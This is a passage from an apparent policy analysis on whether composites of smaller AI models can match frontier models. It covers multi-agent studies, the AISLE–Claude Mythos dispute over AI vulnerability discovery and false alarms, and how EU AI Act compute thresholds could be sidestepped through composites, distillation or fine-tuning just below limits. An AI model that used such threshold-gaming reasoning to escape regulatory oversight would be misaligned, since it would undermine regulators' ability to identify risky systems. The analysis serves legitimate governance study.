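A fair comparison gives the single model the same tools and budget as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as single agents and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, an orchestrator directed them. In the third, they debated, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents. The prompts and tools stayed the same, and a single agent got more rounds of work to make up for having no teammates.

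The results, as relative changes from the single agent's average score, depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Everyday office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, an orchestrated team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. The work divides easily, since one agent can read company filings while another looks for news. In the planning game, each step depends on the last. A single agent crafted a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, checking the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting was necessary, and the messages between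 agents took up budget that a single agent could have used for thinking.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent got more than about 45% of a task right. Errors spread further in teams with no checks on the work. The evidence is thinner for software repair and command-line work, where each setup attempted only 20 problems, so a single problem moves the score by five points. Their statistical model uses properties of the team and the task to predict scores, but explains only about 37% of the variation. It is better at predicting which design will do best, and was right in 87% of held-out cases.

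The study compares each model's team with that same model alone. It doesn't compare a team of small models with one large model, so it can't settle premise 2 directly. It does show that a team is a poor replacement for a better model on sequential work, where all four team designs did worse than the single model. Scores also rose with the strength of the underlying models in every kind of team.

Even where a team of agents does well, it may not be the most efficient option. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced teams with one agent that had a library of skills, roughly one for each role in the team. The single agent performed nearly as well as the teams, with far fewer tokens and less delay, but it started choosing skills badly when the library contained too many similar ones. Where the method works, a single frontier model can fill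 every role in the team.

### Cheap models on narrow and long tasks

Small models compare best with large ones on well-defined jobs, where the surrounding software handles much of the task. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested a database system that uses a language model to answer the parts of a query that ordinary database operations can't. On text and images, the system with small open-weight models matched or outperformed systems built on closed models, at 1/390th of the cost. The small models were much worse on audio, so a buyer who tested only text and images would have wrongly concluded that the systems matched.

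Another recent case is CTI-REALM, a benchmark in which an agent turns intelligence about cyberattacks into rules for detecting them. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found that single open-weight models with tools matched the strongest closed models if they had enough turns to finish. One of them, GLM-5.3-flash, did so for less than a tenth of the cost. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* reports that the company's composite security product, Fugu Cyber, performs about as well as Mythos Preview on this benchmark and one other. If a single cheap model can match the leaders on CTI-REALM, Fugu Cyber's result there is weak evidence for the value of combining models.

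The study's benchmark scores five stages of the work separately, and no model was best at all of them, so a builder could combine models by sending each stage to the one that does it best. The study suggests this as the next step but hasn't yet shown that the combination would do better.

The best evidence that cheap models can handle long tasks comes from formal mathematics, where software checks every step. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes turning a textbook into machine-checkable proofs, which takes months of continuous model use. Two units of material cost $4.24 with an open DeepSeek model, compared with an estimated $26.68 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The team concluded that open models could do part of the work, and it plans to split the job between two smaller models, one to write and review the statements and one to prove them.

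For research without a checker, however, such as general work in theoretical physics, *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) reports that open models are noticeably less useful than frontier models, and that rules of thumb put them six months to a year behind. The paper warns that theorists who had to rely on open models alone would be at a disadvantage. This is users' judgement of single models, and an orchestrator might narrow the gap.

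The one direct test of a composite on research work suggests that a composite wouldn't narrow the gap by much. Sakana AI had Fugu-Ultra and three leading models each run 123 experiments over about 14 hours to improve the training of a small language model. They were scored on the trained model's error in predicting text, so lower is better. Over three repeats, Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the best single model 0.9781. Sakana AI treats this as an initial demonstration that a composite can outperform any single agent at such work. But the difference is only 0.0007, and each system's results varied by more than that between repeats (the standard deviations were 0.0019 and 0.0011). The result is better described as a tie between a single frontier model and a composite that could call on several.

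### AISLE and Mythos

The best-known claim that small models can match a frontier model concerns computer security. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would give only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, which Mythos found and exploited on its own.

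Within two days, the security firm AISLE published tests suggesting that much of this was possible with small, cheap models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort reported that all eight models tested detected the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model, including the expertise built into it, and that Anthropic's framing overstated how exclusive these abilities are.

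#### What the models saw

Mythos had searched whole codebases, whereas the eight models each received the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, an explanation of where its input came from, and a request to assess the function's security. They answered in a single reply, without tools. In some tests, the prompts also included hints about what to consider.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no* argues that this makes the task much easier. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* likened the difference to finding a needle in a haystack versus telling a needle from a single straw. The essay also notes that well-known commentators, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus, had quoted AISLE's report.

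Fort had listed this limitation in the report and called the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search. In response to it, he argued that a well-designed scaffold would pick out suspicious functions and present them in much the same way. That is plausible, and a cheap model could also check every function in turn. But checking every function is practical only if the model seldom flags harmless code.

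#### False alarms

The original tests of the FreeBSD flaw didn't measure this. After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and gave six models both versions three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

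At those rates, an alarm is weak evidence. The models flag faulty code every time and repaired code two-thirds of the time, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a real flaw by only 1.5. If 5 of the 10,000 functions in a codebase are vulnerable, the models would flag all 5, along with more than 6,600 harmless ones. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably much lower, since the repaired function is a near copy of a faulty one. But even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms alongside the 5 real flaws.

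One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right in all six of its runs. Three runs on repaired code are too few to show that it is reliable, because a model that was wrong half the time would pass all three one time in eight. GPT-OSS-120b also raised a false alarm in another of Fort's tests, where a short program looked unsafe but wasn't. The results don't include Mythos, so they give no false-alarm rate for it either.

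The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole problem, another model got most of it, and one rated the code as robust. So at least one small model gave the right answer on each of Fort's tests, but it wasn't always the same model. A majority vote would have missed the full OpenBSD problem and flagged the repaired FreeBSD code as vulnerable. A composite of these models would need an independent way to check the flaws they report, such as running the program to see whether it fails. Anthropic's scaffold for Mythos did something like this. Fort didn't test whether small models could produce the inputs needed for such a check.

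#### Finding and exploiting

Turning a flaw into a working attack is a separate skill. Fort described an obstacle that Mythos had overcome in attacking FreeBSD and asked the models how they would deal with it. None found Mythos's solution, though several proposed others, which Fort considered plausible but hadn't tried. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covered AISLE's report and a second replication. It notes that both left open the possibility that Mythos is better at building usable attacks, while expecting any such advantage to shrink.

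#### The firm's product

AISLE has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells the kind of system that Fort, its founder and chief scientist, says matters more than the model. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* now cites the tests. Anthropic also has an interest in how people see Mythos. AISLE did publish the full transcripts and add the unfavourable test two days after the announcement, which makes its report easier to trust.

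AISLE's system found all 12 of the vulnerabilities fixed in a single release of OpenSSL, which secures much of the internet's traffic, and more than 180 in other projects. In a reply under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no*, Fort objected that the critic had confused "toy experiments with tiny models" with this record. He says AISLE's record matches and sometimes surpasses that of Mythos.

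The distinction is important, but it doesn't help the argument for premise 2. The small models in the experiments worked alone, and the full system that has the track record also uses larger models. Fort says that AISLE used Anthropic's models among others, though they didn't consistently do better than the rest. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (June 2026) described AISLE's product as a combination of proprietary models and fine-tuned open ones. The evidence therefore doesn't include a composite limited to small models. AISLE could settle much of the dispute by running its full system on a fresh codebase with only the small models and reporting the false alarms.

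### Where premise 2 holds

For narrow work that is easy to check reliably, premise 2 is probably already true. Small models with good software around them have matched much larger ones at database queries and at writing detection rules, and they have produced useful formal proofs at a fraction of the cost. The same is probably true of finding known kinds of software flaw, provided that the system can test whether the flaws it suspects are real. Most of these results come from one model with tools, so they are stronger evidence that a scaffold can make up for a smaller model than that several models can.

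The case that a composite can match a frontier model is weaker for a broad mix of tasks. Only Sakana AI's products have good results across many benchmarks, and the ones whose components are known contain frontier models. In other systems, combining components usually adds a few points to the best component's score. That could be enough to match a frontier model that is slightly ahead, as it was on FRAMES, but it fell far short on Humanity's Last Exam.

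There is currently little reason to believe premise 2 for long tasks where each step depends on the last, or for open-ended research. Teams did worse than single agents at sequential planning, and a composite of leading models only tied with one of them at improving a training method. Nobody has yet run the right test for the hardest tasks, such as building a new kind of attack, but the small models' ideas about FreeBSD make it unwise to assume that those models would fail.

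Premise 2 is easier to satisfy if a composite only has to match some model above the threshold, not necessarily one of today's best. If open models are only six months to a year behind the frontier, the best of them have already overtaken many older models that were above the threshold. A composite of models below the threshold could probably match some of those older models too, though a single recent model might be enough.

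On this evidence, the original test case would probably fall behind frontier models on long research projects. Variant B contains a frontier model, so it should do about as well as that model on most tasks if its router doesn't send too much of the work elsewhere.

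## Training compute as the trigger

The AI Act began as a law about AI systems. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, it originally defined these systems in a technologically neutral way and made their providers mainly responsible. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added separate rules for general-purpose models and used training compute to determine when the strictest duties apply.

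### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training it. The usual formula is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the formula against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The largest model in the test case, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, could be one with 100 billion parameters and about 13 trillion tokens of training data.

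Compute is useful to regulators because of scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, add practical advantages. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost. They estimate, using chip prices they call optimistic, that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. A threshold this high exempts most small developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also stresses this advantage.

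Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They therefore want compute to serve only as a first filter. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the safeguards required would depend on the test results. In general, they argue, the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be.

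*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that requiring developers to register large models has little downside, and that cost and compute may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI systems well.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the model developer Cohere, made the main case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). She argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that better data and methods can make a model more capable without adding to its compute. She also saw no clear scientific basis for setting the threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26.

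Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, warns that developers may game the compute count instead of addressing risks. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that start-ups, academics and most Chinese companies already try hard to use less compute because they have little of it, and that a threshold gives developers another reason to do so.

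In reply, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but says frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Erben and colleagues add that the EU can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, so it needn't lower the threshold whenever small models improve. They would use compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

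These replies are convincing if the aim is to spot the next frontier model early, since it will probably come from one of the largest training runs. They are less convincing for identifying everyone who can offer a given level of capability, because the compute needed to reach that level falls over time and combining mid-sized models may also achieve it.

Heim and Koessler's claim that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent is also weaker for composites. They argue that a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model, if the architecture and training method stay the same. But someone who builds a composite adds parts to existing models and doesn't have to reduce the compute used to train any of them. Heim and Koessler class calls to other models as part of the system, not the model, so their proposed measure excludes the compute used to train those other models.

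They would also leave fine-tuning and other later enhancements out of the count, although they cite estimates that these can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They say that scaling laws describe the main training run, and that recounting for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. They want regulators to allow for these gains when choosing the threshold and testing the model. That allowance would have to be large, because a fivefold gain would make the test case's largest model equivalent to one trained using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU threshold.

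### How much training compute developers can save

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates how much four techniques reduce training compute and proposes a legal fix for each. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it with the AI Act and a US executive order in mind. The order, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations, is no longer in force.

One proposal is to count fine-tuning only if it adds more than 15% to the original compute, an estimate of the smallest increase that makes a model detectably better. Loss varied by about 1% in the experiments behind one well-known scaling law, so the proposal treats a 2% fall as the smallest reliable improvement. Under that law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2% fall therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which the proposal rounds up to 15%.

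The figure marks where an improvement becomes measurable, which may be well short of where a model becomes risky. It also assumes that fine-tuning works like more of the original training, but the proposal cites one method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Still, counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone at the end of 2024. The test case's fine-tuning comes to 12.5%, so it wouldn't count under this proposal.

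The second technique is reusing existing models, for instance through distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut compute by a factor of up to about 10, but their evidence is uneven. Some of it concerns model size rather than compute, such as a student model 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. Some comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), where agents taught by existing ones needed only about a tenth of the steps to match agents trained from scratch. In the language-model experiments they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of only 2.5.

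One proposal is to either lower the training-compute threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU, or regulate any model whose teacher exceeded the threshold. The second rule would also cover a developer who trains a large model, never releases it, and sells only its student.

In model expansion, a developer copies a small trained model's parameters into part of a larger model and then trains the larger one. The estimated saving in training compute is 20% to 76%. Many of the experiments behind this estimate used models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, so savings for frontier models could be quite different.

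The last technique is to use more inference compute. Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per request can substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. Gains then usually level off, except in maths and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount can substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. Pistillo and Villalobos note that developers may find this uneconomic, because they pay the extra cost on every request.

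Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that all these figures come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings. They leave scaffolds for later research, and their four techniques don't include joining separately trained models into one product. It would also be a mistake to multiply the estimates for reuse, expansion and extra inference into a 4,000-fold cut in training compute (10 × 4 × 100), because they come from different models and tasks, and a model that has already gained from one technique may gain less from the next.

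### What counts as cumulative compute in the EU

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training, but the Act doesn't fully specify what that includes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study in which Erben and colleagues proposed rules for what to count, but the study doesn't represent the Commission's position. Heim co-wrote it, although its rules cover more than the main training run, which he and Koessler recommended measuring.

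The basic rule is to count all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters and all computation that produces training material specific to that model. One example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took only about 10^11. The computation used to choose moves counts because the moves depended on what the model had learned so far and would have been much less useful for training another model. Text that a model generates for general use in training doesn't count, because other developers could reuse it. This exclusion seems to conflict with the Act, whose recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

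Developers would make two estimates of compute, one based on the model's size and data and one based on the hardware they used, and report the geometric mean of the two. They could leave minor steps out of their detailed records if these made up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for them.

The two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The test case's largest model has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, including fine-tuning. If that were the lower of two estimates and the other were 1.4 times higher, their geometric mean would be about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. The test case treats its figures as exact, but a real firm this close to the threshold couldn't be sure whether its model exceeded it.

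For combined models, the count depends on how the builder joins them:

| How the builder joins the models | What Erben and colleagues would count | The test case's three general models |
|---|---|---|
| A router or an ensemble | Each model separately | 9 × 10^24 at most |
| A mixture-of-experts network made from existing models | The largest model | 9 × 10^24 |
| Merging the parameters into a single new set | All the training, with any shared base model counted once | 1.9 × 10^25 if they share no base |

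The same three models could therefore fall on either side of the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues don't add up the training compute of models behind a router or in an ensemble, because nothing changes the models' parameters and because such combinations typically don't produce abilities that none of the models has. That is reasonable for voting and for routing single questions, but less safe for long tasks, where Sakana AI's router outperformed either of two models by switching between them.

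Erben and colleagues admit that counting only the largest model in a mixture could let developers hide compute. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 rather than 10^26. They see no evidence that developers would do this widely, and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if it happens. They also leave out the inference compute that customers use, because they see the threshold as a rule for model developers.

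### Four ways to count a composite

A legislature that wanted a compute threshold to cover composites could count the largest part, the sum of the parts, the sum plus an allowance for inference, or the compute that a single model would need to perform equally well. The results for the original test case are:

| Counting rule | Result in FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest part | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
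| Sum of the parts | 1.9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Sum plus inference, at 1,000 times the normal amount per request | 1.9 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated equivalent compute | Depends on the task | Possibly | Probably not on most tasks |

Variant B exceeds both thresholds under the first three rules, because its closed model does so alone.

Counting only the training compute of the largest part is the simplest rule, but it ignores combination. The firm could add ten more models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and its count wouldn't change.

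Adding up the training compute of the parts puts the test case over the EU threshold. The same would be true of an app that let users pick one of the same models from a menu, although the app would be no more capable than the best of them. A router with 40 small models of 3 × 10^23 FLOP each would also cross the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even if none of the models was near the frontier. The sum doesn't depend on how well the orchestrator is designed.

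A simple sum can also count the same training more than once. Suppose a firm makes three versions of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, using 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning for each. Adding the totals for the three versions gives 2.43 × 10^25 FLOP, but training them took only 8.3 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues' rule for merged models would solve this by counting the shared base once, provided the firm knew where its models came from. The rule wouldn't help with models distilled from the same teacher, which may have learned much the same things in separate training runs.

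Summing also loses some of the advantages that made compute attractive. The firm in the test case paid for only 10^24 FLOP of training, about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, yet it would cross a threshold meant to single out developers with far larger budgets. A firm that uses closed models may not know the training compute figures it has to add. By Heim and Koessler's principle, a measure this crude could justify a short notification to the regulator, but hardly a full set of safety duties. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the test case's total would fall below it.

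Inference is harder to include because a raw count of its operations gives a regulator very little information. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer, roughly one ten-billionth of the compute used to train the test case's parts. The total across all customers' requests would be larger, but it would measure the product's popularity.

Pistillo and Villalobos instead convert unusually high inference into equivalent training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses 10^11 FLOP per request, and its developer raises this to 10^15. They treat the increase as worth a factor of 100 in training compute, which brings the total to 10^26. (They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

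The same conversion would put the test case above even the American threshold if it used 1,000 times the normal inference compute. But with that much inference, any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would exceed the EU threshold, and hundreds of such models already existed when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote. A user might push a product over a threshold just by changing a setting. The baseline of 10^11 FLOP is also a problem, because a model with 50 billion parameters uses about that much to produce one token. Unless regulators defined a normal length for answers, an ordinary reply of 1,000 tokens would already use 1,000 times the baseline.

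Estimated equivalent compute comes closest to what premise 2 describes. A draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included a similar test. It covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The final bill dropped this test. A regulator could run the benchmarks on a composite and use scaling laws to estimate how much compute a single model would need to get the same scores. Erben and colleagues suggest using such estimates to check the compute that developers report.

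The test case reaches the EU threshold if combining its parts helps as much as training its largest model with 11% more compute, so the estimate would have to be very precise to settle the case. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, 11% more compute lowers loss by about 1.6%, less than the 2% they consider detectable. The estimate would also vary by task, because combining models helps far more with finding software flaws than with choosing between research programmes. The regulator could make the estimate only once the product existed, and by then it would have tested what the product can do, so converting the test scores into FLOP would add little.

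## Model and system in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no rule that adds up the training compute of models working side by side. But it regulates finished products as well as models, so a firm that assembles a composite has its own duties. These depend mainly on the product's purpose, whereas the strictest duties on models depend on how capable the models are. A firm can therefore comply fully with the Act without finding out how dangerous its composite is.

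### Duties on systems

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. An AI system is a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition does not limit the number of models, so a router with five models behind it can be one system. The system's provider is whoever develops it or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even if they trained none of the models.

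The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to every system and cover harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, among other things. Two more prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, including one on systems that create non-consensual intimate material, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, and to add machine-readable marks to the content their systems generate.

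Marking text is particularly difficult for composite systems. One common method slightly biases the model's choice of words, leaving a pattern that software can detect. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) warns that heavy editing can destroy this pattern. In a layered ensemble, the last model rewrites the other models' drafts, so any marks in those drafts may disappear. The duty to mark text also falls on the system's provider rather than the model's. The firm in the test case could build marking into its open-weight models, but in variant B it would depend on the closed model's developer for this kind of mark.

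The heaviest system duties apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible.

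These duties haven't started yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

#### When several parts count as one system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several AI systems as one if they form a larger system and together materially influence a decision about an individual case. Suppose a recruitment product uses one model to extract facts from CVs, another to summarise them and a third to rank the candidates. The extraction step alone might qualify for the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but it wouldn't as part of the product, because it feeds the ranking. The draft applies the same principle to agents that work through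 linked actions. The stated purpose is to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system.

A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons said the draft effectively prevents artificial segmentation. Slaughter and May are less satisfied because the draft leaves unclear where one system ends and the next begins, and whether the same approach applies outside the high-risk rules.

Under the draft, if a provider presents a product as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the product would be high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. This makes it harder than it first appears for a general composite to fall outside both sets of rules. The draft isn't binding, and the final version won't be either.

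Under Article 25, a customer who changes a product's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. If a customer of the firm in the test case ignored the firm's instructions and used the product to screen job applicants, the customer might have to meet the high-risk requirements. Slaughter and May call treating the customer as the provider a "legal fiction", since many of a provider's duties require knowledge of the system that a customer may not have. A customer of a composite would find these duties especially hard to meet, because even the firm that assembled it might know little about how the models were trained.

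### Duties on general-purpose models

The duties on a general-purpose model apply whatever people use it for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an initial indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech doesn't qualify, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

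The developer of a qualifying model has duties on documentation, copyright and training data, and must also give information to firms that build on the model. The documentation and information duties don't apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and the model has no systemic risk. A firm that builds on such models may therefore have no legal right to the information it needs to assess them. Publishing the weights isn't enough for this exemption. For instance, the guidelines exclude licences that ban commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users.

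Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate a model if it decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. These criteria include the model's size, training data, number of users and autonomy, and the tools it can access.

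According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the model rules still apply when someone builds the model into a system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects, the model and the system. By the same reasoning, the test case contains four: three general-purpose models and one system.

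The Act's term for a product like the test case is "general-purpose AI system", meaning a system that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. The Act uses the term in its rules on marking content and on changing a product's purpose, but it attaches no set of duties to the term and has no systemic-risk category for systems.

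### How the Commission counts compute

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes compute used to make synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Tests, failed experiments and publicly accessible synthetic data don't count.

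When a model is distilled, the compute used to train its teacher doesn't count toward the threshold either, though the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data does. A teacher with 500 billion parameters uses about 10^24 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, while its own training may have taken a hundred times as much. Slaughter and May give distilled models as an example of capable models that the threshold could miss. A firm could build a composite entirely from such models.

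The guidelines are stricter for models whose weights a developer combines. All the training behind the combined weights counts, whether the developer merges them, averages them or uses existing weights as a starting point. This seems to cover a mixture-of-experts network made from existing models, for which Erben and colleagues would have counted only the largest model. If so, the Commission has closed the loophole they acknowledged.

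A router or an ensemble doesn't combine its models' weights. The guidelines have no rule for adding together the training compute of the test case's general models, so the largest count for any one model stays below the threshold. Merging the three models into one, if that were possible, would raise the count above it.

Even for a single model, developers' compute estimates need only be accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports using 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train the test case's largest model, before fine-tuning, could in good faith have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

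### The one-third rule

A firm that changes someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the changed model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm above that threshold has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the new training data, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the firm also has all the systemic-risk duties.

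The fine-tuning in the test case uses 12.5% of the original compute, well below the one-third threshold. The firm would need about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to cross it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives a similar example, in which a company does modest fine-tuning on a model, sells a chatbot under its own brand and remains only a system provider.

The rule leaves a gap when fine-tuning falls just below its compute threshold. If the firm used 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning, the model's total would be 1.03 × 10^25, enough for a presumption of systemic risk. But the fine-tuning would be only 29% of the original compute, so the firm wouldn't be the provider under the indicator. The original developer wouldn't clearly be responsible either, because someone else made the change. The Commission could argue that crossing the 10^25 threshold is itself a significant change, but the guidelines don't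 state this explicitly.

A fixed threshold applies to firms that don't know the original model's training compute, couldn't be expected to know it and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, they must compare their own compute with a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The test case's fine-tuning used 30 times that amount, so the same firm could be a model provider or not, depending on whether it can estimate the original compute. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a hundred times higher, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same fine-tuning would fall below it.

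Compute is also a poor measure of some changes. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, notes that modifications using little compute can greatly alter a model's behaviour and risks. The one-third figure is only indicative, so it doesn't rule out treating such a modifier as a provider, but the modifier has no clear warning of this.

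### The test case under both sets of rules

The original test case comes out as follows, assuming that the firm knows the compute figures.

| Part | Status | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Three general models | General-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP | Basic duties for each developer, fewer under a qualifying open-source licence |
| Fine-tuning | 12.5% of the original compute | Probably no model duties for the firm |
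| Code-analysis model | Narrow, and below 10^23 FLOP | None as a general-purpose model |
| Router and code-execution tool | Components of the system | None separately |
| Whole product | General-purpose AI system | Prohibitions and transparency for the firm, plus high-risk duties if the purpose qualifies |

The firm's duties beyond the prohibitions and transparency rules depend on how it presents the product. If it advertises a general assistant without excluding any uses, the product would be high-risk under the draft guidelines, with high-risk duties starting on 2 December 2027. If it sells the product as a safety component for a regulated machine or device that needs outside assessment, those duties start on 2 August 2028. They will probably never apply if the firm consistently excludes the high-risk uses or sells a tool only for finding flaws in ordinary software.

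Some companies already exclude high-risk uses from their platforms. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells a platform of several chatbots built on GPT-4. It excluded high-risk uses through its policy and technical measures, and concluded that it was neither the provider of a high-risk system nor a model provider. Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells a platform for building agents for banks and insurers, also excludes high-risk uses. With legal advice, it classified itself in most cases as a distributor rather than a provider. That classification seems generous for a company that adds its own functions to other firms' models and hosts the result, though its role depends on how each client uses the platform. Both companies' conclusions are self-assessments, and the IT company took advice from the employer of one of the article's writers.

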